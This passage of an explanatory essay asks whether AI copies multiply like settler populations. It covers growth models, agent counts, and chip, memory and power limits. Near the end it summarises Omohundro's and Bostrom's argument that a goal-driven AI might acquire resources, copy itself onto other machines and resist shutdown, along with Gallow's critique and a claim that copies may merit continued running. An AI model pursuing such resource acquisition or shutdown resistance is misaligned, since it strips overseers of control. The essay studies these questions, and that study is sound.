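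If profit drives copying, the number of AI copies would also rise and fall faster than a settler population. An operator can start thousands of copies in the week they become profitable and switch them off in the week they stop being profitable. Colonial parents didn't need a child to pay for itself in 13 weeks, or at all, and no one could reverse earlier births when land became expensive.

### Workers as a factory product

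The boom described so far is confined to one market and ends when the price falls far enough. Many economists think the effect would be larger if copies could do almost every kind of work.

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog, estimates that existing factories could double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, whereas the world economy takes about fifteen years to double. The economy grows more slowly because extra machines are of little use without more people to work with them, and factories cannot make people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives the same reason why the stock of machines has not already exploded.

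Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, turn this into a calculation. They call growth explosive when the world's yearly output rises 30% above its previous peak, roughly ten times the usual rate. One of their models starts from a standard production function:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Y is output, L the number of workers, K the value of machines and buildings, and A a measure of how productively the economy uses both. The weight on labour, α, is set at 0.7. If the workforce is fixed, doubling capital multiplies output by only 2^0.3, an increase of 23%. The next doubling costs twice as much and again adds only 23%, so adding capital alone soon stops being worthwhile. If L and K both double, output doubles too, and the economy has twice as much to invest in the next round.

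AI that can replace a human worker would let investors buy more L as well as more K:

yearly change in L = s × f × Y / c − wear

yearly change in K = s × (1 − f) × Y − wear

Here s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, f is the part of the investment that goes on AI workers, and c is the cost of one AI worker in computing and electricity. Growth is fastest when f equals α, which means spending 70 cents of every invested dollar on AI workers. With figures for the American economy in 2019, and leaving out wear, the growth rate comes to about

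1,262 × s / c^0.7

If an AI worker costs $15,000 and the economy saves 20% of its output, the economy would grow 30% a year. Output, machines and AI workers would all double every 2.3 years. This growth would not require new inventions or cheaper chips.

A lot depends on the $15,000 figure, which combines the price of computing with an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. If the estimate is instead 10^16, towards the upper end of those Erdil and Besiroglu use, the formula gives about 6% a year, and they agree that explosive growth then looks unlikely at 2023 prices.

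Their arithmetic also seems to contain a mistake. They divide a chip's cost by everything it computes in three years, so their $15,000 buys one year of brain-scale computing, but the formula should use the cost of adding a permanent worker. On their own figures for the chip, that is about $37,500. At a saving rate of 20%, growth then drops to 16%, and replacing chips every three years would use up all of it. But they also report that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, which would have brought the cost back to around $16,000 by 2026. They accept that if hardware wears out at about 30% a year, the economy would have to save 40% of its output, as some East Asian countries have done. The calculation shows that explosive growth is possible on fairly ordinary assumptions, but modest changes to those assumptions could prevent it.

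The case gets stronger if AI workers also do research, because A then rises as well. The condition for growth to keep speeding up is

r + d > 1

where r measures how much new technology extra research brings, and d how strongly output responds to all the inputs that money can buy. Erdil and Besiroglu take r to be about 0.32 from earlier work on American productivity, so d must be more than 0.68. If every input were for sale, d would be 1. Land or some other fixed input could therefore hold output back quite a lot without stopping the acceleration.

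The same family of models offers a reason no economy has sustained such growth before. Research and production both needed people, so long-run growth could not get far ahead of population growth. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that even if every woman had ten children who survived to adulthood, economic growth would top out in the high single digits or low double digits.

They then go through nine objections and give five of them a 10% to 33% chance of preventing explosive growth. These five include regulation, shortages of inputs such as land and energy, and slow automation. The other four get less than 10%. If the nine were independent, the chance that none of them would prevent explosive growth would be only about a quarter. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not, since AI good enough to get round one obstacle would probably get round others. They conclude that, if human-level AI arrives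 this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", meaning a probability of 33% to 66%. They consider anything under 20% unreasonably low.

### Growth theory since then

In Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review that they revised in 2025, the simplest case is one where machines can do everything people do:

Y = A × K + B × L

A is now the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A stays constant, the stock of machines grows exponentially. If research raises A, the number of machines might double one year and triple the next. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to population growth through immigration. If the robots have the same mix of skills as the people already there, wages return to their original level once investors have supplied enough capital for the larger workforce.

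They also estimate how much land and other natural resources would slow growth. In their model, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs in fixed supply. Those inputs now include labour as well as natural resources, and their share is about two thirds. If machines replaced labour, only natural resources would remain, with a share below 5%. Technological progress of 1% a year would then support growth of 20% a year rather than 1.5%. This assumes that the share stays low. If adding machines made land and minerals steadily more expensive, as settlement did with farmland near the towns, the share would rise and growth would slow.

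Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, also supposes that computers can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, but his model does not produce explosive growth. Output grows at the same rate as the stock of compute, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a person, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, so if compute grows 5% a year, output does too. Growth is faster in Erdil and Besiroglu's model because output is used to buy more compute, a connection Restrepo leaves out.

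*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI raises output, and the extra output finances more compute for training models, running them and doing experiments, which improves the AI further. The loop can run through a whole country's output or one AI company's revenue. The paper describes the company loop as already under way, and able to speed up AI progress with little effect on the wider economy. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds data to the loop. In its model, data and capital make each other more useful, and increasing both can produce unlimited growth, while increasing only one cannot.

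Copies might also multiply without using more hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls efficiency gains "population growth for AI labor", because they let the same chips run more automated researchers. Demand for chips and power rises only if cheaper copies lead somebody to buy more hardware. This could happen because, as in the payback example, a lower cost per copy makes more copies profitable, but demand would then grow more slowly than the number of copies.

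### Skills, buyers and hardware

The loop can start without human-level AI. A system that only drafts contracts can bring in enough revenue to buy more hardware if customers pay enough for the drafts. Expanding from one market to the whole economy requires something close to human-level ability, particularly for making chips, laying cables and building power stations. According to *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), physical work may need so much computing that people keep doing it long after machines take over mathematics and logic. Human labour would then remain the scarce input, as it is now.

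Physical production matters more to resource demand than the rest of the economy does. Trammell and Korinek describe a case where machines can replace people in making machines but not in providing what consumers buy. In that case, the stock of machines can grow very fast while consumption grows more slowly. Demand for chips and power could therefore explode without people's lives changing nearly as fast.

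The copies' work also needs buyers. An immigrant buys food and rents a house, but a copy consumes little beyond its hardware and power, so either each human would have to consume far more or investors would have to buy most of what the copies produced. Erdil and Besiroglu think human consumption has plenty of room to grow. Bringing everyone in a typical country up to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over, with no new technology. If investors were the main buyers, copies would cover their costs largely by helping to build hardware for more copies. Like Belich's settler booms, such growth would depend on lenders staying confident.

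Financing could also fail because investment depends partly on people's savings from wages. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that rapid automation could cut wages before the machines bring in enough income to replace those savings. They call the stage at which the owners of machines and AI save enough from their income to pay for further automation by themselves "automation breakaway". Machines might be technically able to copy themselves well before then, but the copying would still depend on workers' savings until breakaway.

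Finally, hardware makers have to keep up with demand. The payback example and Erdil and Besiroglu's formula both hold the price of hardware steady however many buyers there are. If a rush of orders tripled the price in the example to $60,000, the first copy would take 40 weeks instead of 13 to pay for another. Erdil and Besiroglu also work out what happens when investment responds to savings with a lag. They regard the effect as small next to the other uncertainties, but by their equations a lag of a little over three years would cut growth from 30% a year to under 19%, well below what they call explosive.

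So far, supply has responded quickly. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in use doubled about every ten months over the six years to early 2026. During that time, information-processing equipment of every kind took less than 2% of American output, so chip buyers had little need to draw resources away from the rest of the economy. One of the two also updated an earlier set of tests to 2025 and found no acceleration in economic growth and little sign of a take-off in the supply chains for robots and computers. Trammell and Korinek caution that if AI research is automated first, economic statistics may give almost no warning.

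## The case that chips and electricity set the pace

An owner who has earned enough to pay for another copy still has to find someone with a server to sell and a site with the power to run it. People who hold the second view can therefore accept the payback argument and still expect hardware and power to limit growth. At any moment, the largest possible number of copies is

copies running = compute available for inference / compute per copy

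If the available compute triples in a year while each copy comes to need half as much, the number of copies can rise sixfold.

This is close to Malthus's reasoning, with chips in place of food, but the supply of AI chips has been growing exponentially. AI can therefore multiply quickly even if hardware sets the pace.

### Counting the copies

The earliest well-known estimate of how many AI copies could run divides the computing used for training by the computing each copy needs. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* (2022), Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. For example, the computing used for a training run of 10^30 calculations could run about 320 million copies for a year if each needed 10^14 calculations a second, or 32 million if each needed ten times as much. For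 GPT-4, which already existed, *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate of something like 300,000 copies, each producing ten words a second.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. The researchers first estimated the company's daily output of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running its models, and GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token. ChatGPT was sending roughly 4 billion messages a day. From these figures, the researchers estimated an output of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

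They then estimated how many tokens equal a day of human work. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so OpenAI's output would match the work of 80 million people. But models often use far more tokens than that to do the same work. On software tasks that METR, an AI testing organisation, had timed with human programmers, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for each hour of human work, which reduces the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million people. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate that the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second would have given only about 100,000 people for the same hardware.

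*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a personal blog post on 01.me, estimates that global compute could support 6.8 million digital employees in March 2026. It suggests they could produce as much code and text as 68 to 680 million people. With ordinary desktop software, however, an agent is hardly faster than a person, because it also has to wait for menus and windows and takes 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

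The latest count of AI agents, in Li and Bye's *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (2026), starts from projected 2025 to 2027 shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside an AI processor. They chose HBM because they think it limits how much AI hardware anyone can make. They calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips, or equivalents, this memory could equip, then multiplied by the number of sessions each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running the most capable models at the same time. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which Stewart (2026) describes in *The Epoch Brief* as the upper bound.

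These figures are upper limits. Companies still have to build the memory into servers and install the servers in finished data centres, and they also use many of the same machines for training. When Li and Bye estimate revenue, they assume that only a fifth of the compute serves paying customers. On that assumption, customers would have 7 to 34 million top-model agents working for them.

### Why memory limits the number

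Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the details for Kimi K2.6, a large model whose weights are public, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. The chips must read the weights from memory for every new token, whether the rack runs one session or several hundred. In theory, reading them a thousand times takes 0.87 seconds. A second session can share that reading, so it adds very little time.

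Each session's cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes of memory for a request with 8,000 tokens of text. As more sessions join, the chips spend more time on each session's own work, and beyond about 870 sessions the processors are fully occupied. More sessions can still start, but all of them then share the same total output. With 25,000 tokens of text per session, the processors reach that limit at about 130 sessions.

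After adjusting for the performance of real machines, the same researchers estimated how many tokens a second the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce at the end of 2025. The last column shows their totals divided by 35 tokens a second, which they take as the slowest speed users would accept.

| Text each session works on | Tokens per second, all chips | Sessions at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
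| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The number of copies changes fortyfold with no change in the model or the chips. Agents tend to need long texts because they keep rereading what they have already done. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, more than 85% of the tokens agents use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, come from cached text. Rereading cached text takes much less computing than processing it for the first time, but the cache has to stay in memory.

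### What an agent can do

Each agent in Li and Bye's count is a copy of a model like those behind coding tools such as Claude Code. An agent runs all 168 hours of the week, the equivalent of 4.2 people with 40-hour jobs, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has around 100 million knowledge workers. Li and Bye warn that this compares only hours, and that the quality of agents' work varies.

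In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. None met its standard for an employee. Running many copies may not make up for this. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more agents in parallel solves many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly. A million agents could answer a million customers at once and still fail at a task that one agent cannot do. Naam admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like.

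### How fast the inputs are growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The installed stock has grown at a similar rate, rising 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, measured by the chips' maximum computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold over the same year.

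The difference comes from how people measure a chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that an H100 equivalent counts only peak calculations. Li's index also accounts for memory and the links between chips. The 4.6-fold increase may not last. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian account of Li's work, reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. By the same index, a GB300 can do eight times as much agent work as the older H200, but Nvidia's next chip can do only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. In a test with one large model, the GB300 reached about half its calculated capacity.

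| Input | Growth | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth of AI chips | 4.1-fold a year | 6 months | Epoch AI |
| Largest single AI data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold a year | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies | 70% a year | 16 months | Epoch AI |
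| Electricity use of all data centres, projected for 2025–2030 | 14% a year | 62 months | International Energy Agency |

Memory bandwidth, in the first row, is the speed at which chips can read their memory. It has grown quickly, but in 2025 the chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together already used over 90% of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, according to Epoch AI. They also used over 90% of the capacity for advanced packaging, which joins memory and processors into one unit. They used only about 12% of advanced processor production, so they had far more room to expand there. Output of finished chips can still jump, as when Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

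Connecting a data centre to the grid can take longer than building it. According to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Energy and AI* (2025), a data centre can be running in two to three years, but a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. The IEA estimated that delays threatened about a fifth of planned data-centre projects. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power project completed in 2023 had applied for its grid connection nearly five years earlier.

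Capital spending has risen more slowly than computing power because each dollar buys more every year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips become about 30% more cost-effective annually. With spending up 70%, that would increase the computing power bought each year about 2.2-fold.

### A company's share and the world's total

OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. At these rates, growth in the world's supply accounts for a factor of three, and OpenAI's larger share of it for a factor of only about 1.33.

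Some deals change which company uses existing chips without adding to the world's supply. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of around 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic room to run more copies of its AI by taking the same amount of capacity from xAI.

Suppose two companies together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years, 80% within five, and need more than all the compute in the world in under six. Epoch AI calculates that for leading companies to keep quadrupling once they hold most of the world's compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Any forecast of copies that extends a leading company's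 recent growth for a decade leaves out this limit.

### Six doublings of electricity

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. The world generated about 31,000 TWh, or 64 times as much. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 945 TWh in 2030. At that pace, their demand doubles about every 5.2 years and would match the world's 2025 generation after six doublings, or about 31 years.

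| Doublings | Data-centre use (TWh) | Share of 2025 world generation | Year, doubling every year | Year, at the IEA's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 485 | 1.6% | 2025 | 2025 |
| 1 | 970 | 3.1% | 2026 | 2030 |
| 2 | 1,940 | 6.3% | 2027 | 2035 |
| 3 | 3,880 | 12.5% | 2028 | 2041 |
| 4 | 7,760 | 25% | 2029 | 2046 |
| 5 | 15,520 | 50% | 2030 | 2051 |
| 6 | 31,040 | 100% | 2031 | 2056 |

The fast case assumes that electricity supply can keep up with data centres. World generation has recently grown by something like 900 TWh a year. If data centres' electricity use doubled every year, they would need another 485 TWh in the first year and another 970 TWh in the second. The second year's increase would exceed the growth in world generation, so either power companies would have to add generation much faster or other users would have to give up electricity. In the sixth year, data centres would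 need an additional 15,520 TWh, half of what the world generates now.

The fast case also assumes that all data-centre work grows as quickly as AI. AI chips alone may be close to that pace. If the world's chips became more efficient at the same rate as OpenAI's fleet did, a 2.6-fold rise in computing power would have increased their electricity use a little less than twofold in a year. But AI chips account for only part of the electricity data centres use. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed by the AI chips sold up to January 2026 at over 10 gigawatts. Drawing 10 gigawatts all year would use 88 TWh, which is eight and a half doublings below world generation. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described AI's power draw as tens of gigawatts.

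The slow case requires AI's growth to slow considerably. Even if AI started from 88 TWh and accounted for the whole increase to 945 TWh, its electricity use would double only about every two years, while OpenAI's has been doubling in less than eight months. The IEA's projection stops at 2030, so the later dates in the last column assume its projected pace continues.

World electricity generation will keep growing too. If it rises 3% a year, the fast case takes about three months longer to catch up, but the slow case takes 40 years instead of 31.

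### Weak links

Even a very large number of copies may add little to output if they need something scarce that they cannot produce. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They built on the economist William Baumol's observation that when some industries become far more productive than others, the slow ones take up a growing share of spending. In a simple version of their model, output depends on several tasks:

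Y = (w₁ × x₁^ρ + w₂ × x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here x is how much of each task gets done, and w is the share of spending that goes to that task at the start, when every x equals 1. The exponent ρ measures how well one task can replace another. If ρ is 1, extra work on one task fully makes up for missing work on another. If ρ is below zero, each task is essential, and economists call such tasks weak links. The further ρ is below zero, the more closely output follows the scarcest task.

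Take ρ = −1, which with two tasks gives

Y = 1 / (w₁/x₁ + w₂/x₂)

Suppose 60% of the cost of developing new medicines goes to desk work that AI copies can do, such as reading papers and designing molecules, and 40% goes to trials with patients.

| Desk work | Trials | New medicines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.17 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.46 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 2 | 4.85 |

Ten times as much desk work doubles the number of medicines, but another tenfold increase adds only 13%. With 100 times as much desk work, trials take up over 98% of spending, and doubling the number of trials nearly doubles the number of medicines. At that point, the AI's owner would be better off paying for a hospital to run trials than adding another million copies.

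In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones calculated that, with the same value of ρ, an unlimited supply of software would raise total output by only about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of the American economy. Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), fitted a weak-link model to the history of automation in the United States and used it to project future output. Growth speeds up in their model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration.

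Their forecast assumes that people will keep doing some essential tasks and will get better at them only slowly, as in the past. If AI and robots could do every task, human labour would no longer be a weak link, and Aghion, Jones and Jones themselves describe conditions under which growth could then become explosive. Much of the disagreement with Erdil and Besiroglu is therefore about whether some essential task will stay slow. Energy and materials could still be weak links in a fully automated economy.

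The argument is strongest for the hardware. A processor cannot replace memory, and neither works without electricity, so ρ is very negative and whichever is scarcest limits how many servers can run.

### Can money remove the shortages?

Economists' standard reply to arguments about shortages is that a scarce input rises in price, so investors pay for more of it and users find ways to need less. The AI industry since 2023 is a partial test of this reply.

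Investment in computing power grew quickly, but demand grew faster. The largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and sales of computing power grew at least 2.5-fold a year. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that two rough measures of the number of tokens people and businesses used were growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to produce them at a given model size grew 3.4-fold. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by around 30% in 2026, and Anthropic reduced its customers' allowances at busy times. Hardware was therefore limiting the number of copies, at least at the prices companies were charging.

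The shortage might be temporary. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) predicted in May that chips would be short for another 12 to 18 months while manufacturers built new plants. It also forecast that the number of tokens used would rise 24-fold by 2030. That is about 2.2-fold a year from 2026, slower than capacity has been growing. Li and Bye also think there could eventually be more agents than anyone has work for. If a fifth of the capacity they project served paying customers at current prices, annual revenues would be $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. But if AI companies' revenues kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

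Spending has eased shortages of some chip components more than others. Advanced packaging was notoriously scarce in 2023, and manufacturers expanded capacity. Epoch AI estimates that packaging fell from 19% to 15% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%. This fits the weak-link model, in which the scarcest input takes a growing share of spending, though newer chips also carry more memory, which could explain part of the rise. The memory maker Micron expects the shortages to get worse in 2027 and 2028.

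The reply looks better for power. In the interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that the United States could supply enough power and that ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, would be the main constraint by 2030. His interviewer put the cost of renting a gigawatt of AI computing for a year at $10 to $13 billion. At an assumed seven cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $600 million, so tripling its price would add only around 10% to the total. Operators can therefore afford expensive power, and some, including xAI in Memphis, have installed their own gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power.

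But money may become the limiting factor. Capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and Epoch AI expected that by the third quarter the five largest cloud companies would be spending more on it than their businesses brought in. If the total kept growing 70% a year, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. AI would have to be adding a great deal to the economy by then for anyone to finance that. If spending instead levelled off and chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, the computing power sold would still grow about 30% a year, doubling every two years and eight months instead of every nine months.

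## The case that owners and goals, not numbers, decide demand

A settler family had to eat even in bad years, so it needed land or work for as long as it lived. An AI copy has no such needs. Its operator can pause it by saving the text of its session and using the chips for something else. The text of a 25,000-token session takes up about a tenth of a megabyte. The copy can resume months later on a different machine, once that machine has reprocessed the text. If nobody wants the work any more, the operator can delete the session.

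On the third view, demand for AI work determines the number of copies, not the reverse. If a law firm pays to have ten thousand contracts checked, the operator starts enough copies to check them and stops them when they finish. Knowing who is paying, and for what, would then be more useful for forecasting demand for chips and electricity than counting copies. Land speculators are a partial precedent from settler history, since their demand for land didn't depend on family size.

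Stopping copies leaves the hardware in place, though. An owner who has already paid for a server gains by running it whenever the work earns more than the electricity costs. So when demand weakens, prices may fall before many machines go idle. Owners save on hardware later, when they order fewer new machines.

The argument also assumes that a copy has no right to go on running. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, if digital minds matter morally, those that could live for a long time but usually don't might have an especially strong claim to resources for a longer life. If governments recognised such claims, owners could no longer end a copy's demand by deleting it, and copies would be much more like settlers.

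### Falling cost per task

The faster the computing needed for each task falls, the more copies the same chips and power can support. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of reaching a given level of AI performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman based the estimate on five benchmarks, or standard tests, covering mathematics, science and games. For each score, they looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting both the number of tokens the model used and the price of each token.

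Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from a test of doctorate-level science questions. At the start of 2025, an OpenAI model took the test at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched its score for 0.04 cents a question.

The price of reaching a given score fell fastest just after a model first reached it, by an average of 66% a quarter, equivalent to about 75-fold a year. Two years later it was falling by 32% a quarter, equivalent to less than fivefold a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. If so, part of the price drop would reflect lower profits rather than less computing. Chips have also become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If profit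 margins had stayed the same, the computing needed for a given result would have fallen roughly tenfold a year.

Most other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. It also cites estimates that the cost of one correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

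*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked the list prices of models in general, not just the cheapest. At a given level of capability, the price per token fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though it didn't fall at all in the last seven months of that period. The decline came entirely from better models arriving at similar prices, since existing models rarely got much cheaper.

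Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen. This isn't strong evidence against Epoch AI's estimate, because Zhu had only one measurement of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study.

A buyer gets the full saving from falling prices only by sticking to the same tasks and always switching to the cheapest model that can do them. Real buyers often move on to harder work. Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* reported in 2025 that a basic chatbot answer used 50 to 500 tokens, while an agent doing a multi-step job used 100,000 to more than a million. A company that replaces its chatbot with agents may use hundreds or thousands of times as many tokens per request,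 which could offset several years of price cuts.

### When cheaper copies use more

Suppose a million copies each draw one kilowatt, and better software cuts the hardware and power each copy needs by a factor of ten. Total demand then depends on how many more copies people run.

| | Copies | Power per copy | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 million | 1 kilowatt | 1 gigawatt |
| Copies rise fivefold | 5 million | 0.1 kilowatts | 0.5 gigawatts |
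| Copies rise fiftyfold | 50 million | 0.1 kilowatts | 5 gigawatts |

In the second row, the number of copies has grown very fast, but together they need only half as much power as before. In the third, total demand has risen fivefold even though each copy is far more efficient. Total demand stays the same when the number of copies rises tenfold.

Economists describe buyers' response to a lower price by its elasticity, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, and the price of a copy's work falls by the same factor f as the computing it needs, then

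total demand after / total demand before = f^(ε − 1)

If f is ten, the fivefold rise in copies corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.7, and the fiftyfold rise to about 1.7. Total demand rises only if the elasticity is above one.

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows from greater efficiency. When it outweighs the saving, economists call it the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal. Mint's *Tech tycoons have got the economics of AI wrong* points out that rebounds usually cancel only part of the saving. For example, people drive further in cars that use less fuel, but usually not far enough to burn more fuel overall.

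Evidence on AI is mixed. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary estimate of the short-run elasticity, based on data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. It puts the elasticity just above one and concludes that there is limited scope for a Jevons paradox. At an elasticity of 1.1, a tenfold gain in efficiency would raise total demand by only 26%. The response could be larger over several years, because companies need time to invent products that only make sense when AI is cheap.

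Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen more than 90% since 2023. The economist Torsten Slok called this an example of the Jevons paradox. But the two figures cover different periods, and companies may also have spent more because the models had improved.

The pattern then changed, at least among customers of Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards. Their spending on tokens rose 42% in July 2026 but only 1.5% across August and September, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). In October, spending was 1.65% higher than in September, even though the average price of a million tokens fell 21%. If both October changes cover the same month, customers bought about 29% more tokens, which would put the elasticity at roughly 1.07. That is close to Demirer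 and colleagues' estimate, though customers who switched to cheaper models would also have lowered the average price. Eric Glyman, one of Ramp's two chief executives, said the Jevons paradox had broken but acknowledged that this might be temporary.

The rebound could be unusually large for AI because, as *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) notes, a model can use extra computing on the same question by working through longer chains of reasoning or checking more possible answers. Unlike a household, which has little use for extra refrigerators, a company may well pay for repeated checks of an important contract. Owners may therefore use an efficiency gain to make each copy do more work, so use per copy might not fall at all.

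### One goal and many copies

Suppose a museum runs a thousand copies of a model to translate its archive. Together, the copies need enough computing to finish the job, whereas a farmer's eight children might each want a farm. The museum would be happy with fifty faster copies if they could do the job on less hardware. When copies work for different customers, the number of separate wants depends on the customers, not on the number of copies.

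But a single goal can also require a great deal of hardware and power. A system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible could use every chip it obtained. If it ran as one program on a gigawatt of hardware, it would draw as much power as a million one-kilowatt copies, and counting copies would miss nearly all of its demand.

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would have reasons to seek some of the same things. He warned that even a chess-playing robot might try to acquire resources, copy itself onto other machines and resist being turned off, because each would help it win at chess. Nick Bostrom developed the argument, which philosophers now call instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He held that resources, self-preservation and better technology are useful for so many final goals that a wide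 range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

On this argument, even a goal that sounds limited may not limit demand. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check. A goal such as "probably make about a million paperclips, using no more than this budget" would reduce this checking, if engineers could reliably build such a goal into the AI.

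The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the argument in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He used decision theory to work out what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were random. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, keep its desires from changing and make choices that left it more options later. He did not find a general tendency to acquire resources. Roughly speaking, an agent with random desires is as likely to disfavour a future in which it has more resources as to favour it.

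Gallow's result doesn't refute all of Omohundro's argument, because resources often do give an agent more options. Companies also don't choose an AI's goals at random. They train models to complete tasks, and extra computing helps with many tasks. Gallow's criticism is stronger against the claim that nearly any goal would create unlimited demand. Forecasters would have to consider the particular goal, what other goals the system has, and whether more resources eventually stop helping.

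### Minds that are cheap to satisfy

Beyond the food they needed to survive, settlers wanted houses, horses and something to leave to their children, all of which increased the resources each person used. Shulman and Bostrom argue that designers could give digital minds preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once.

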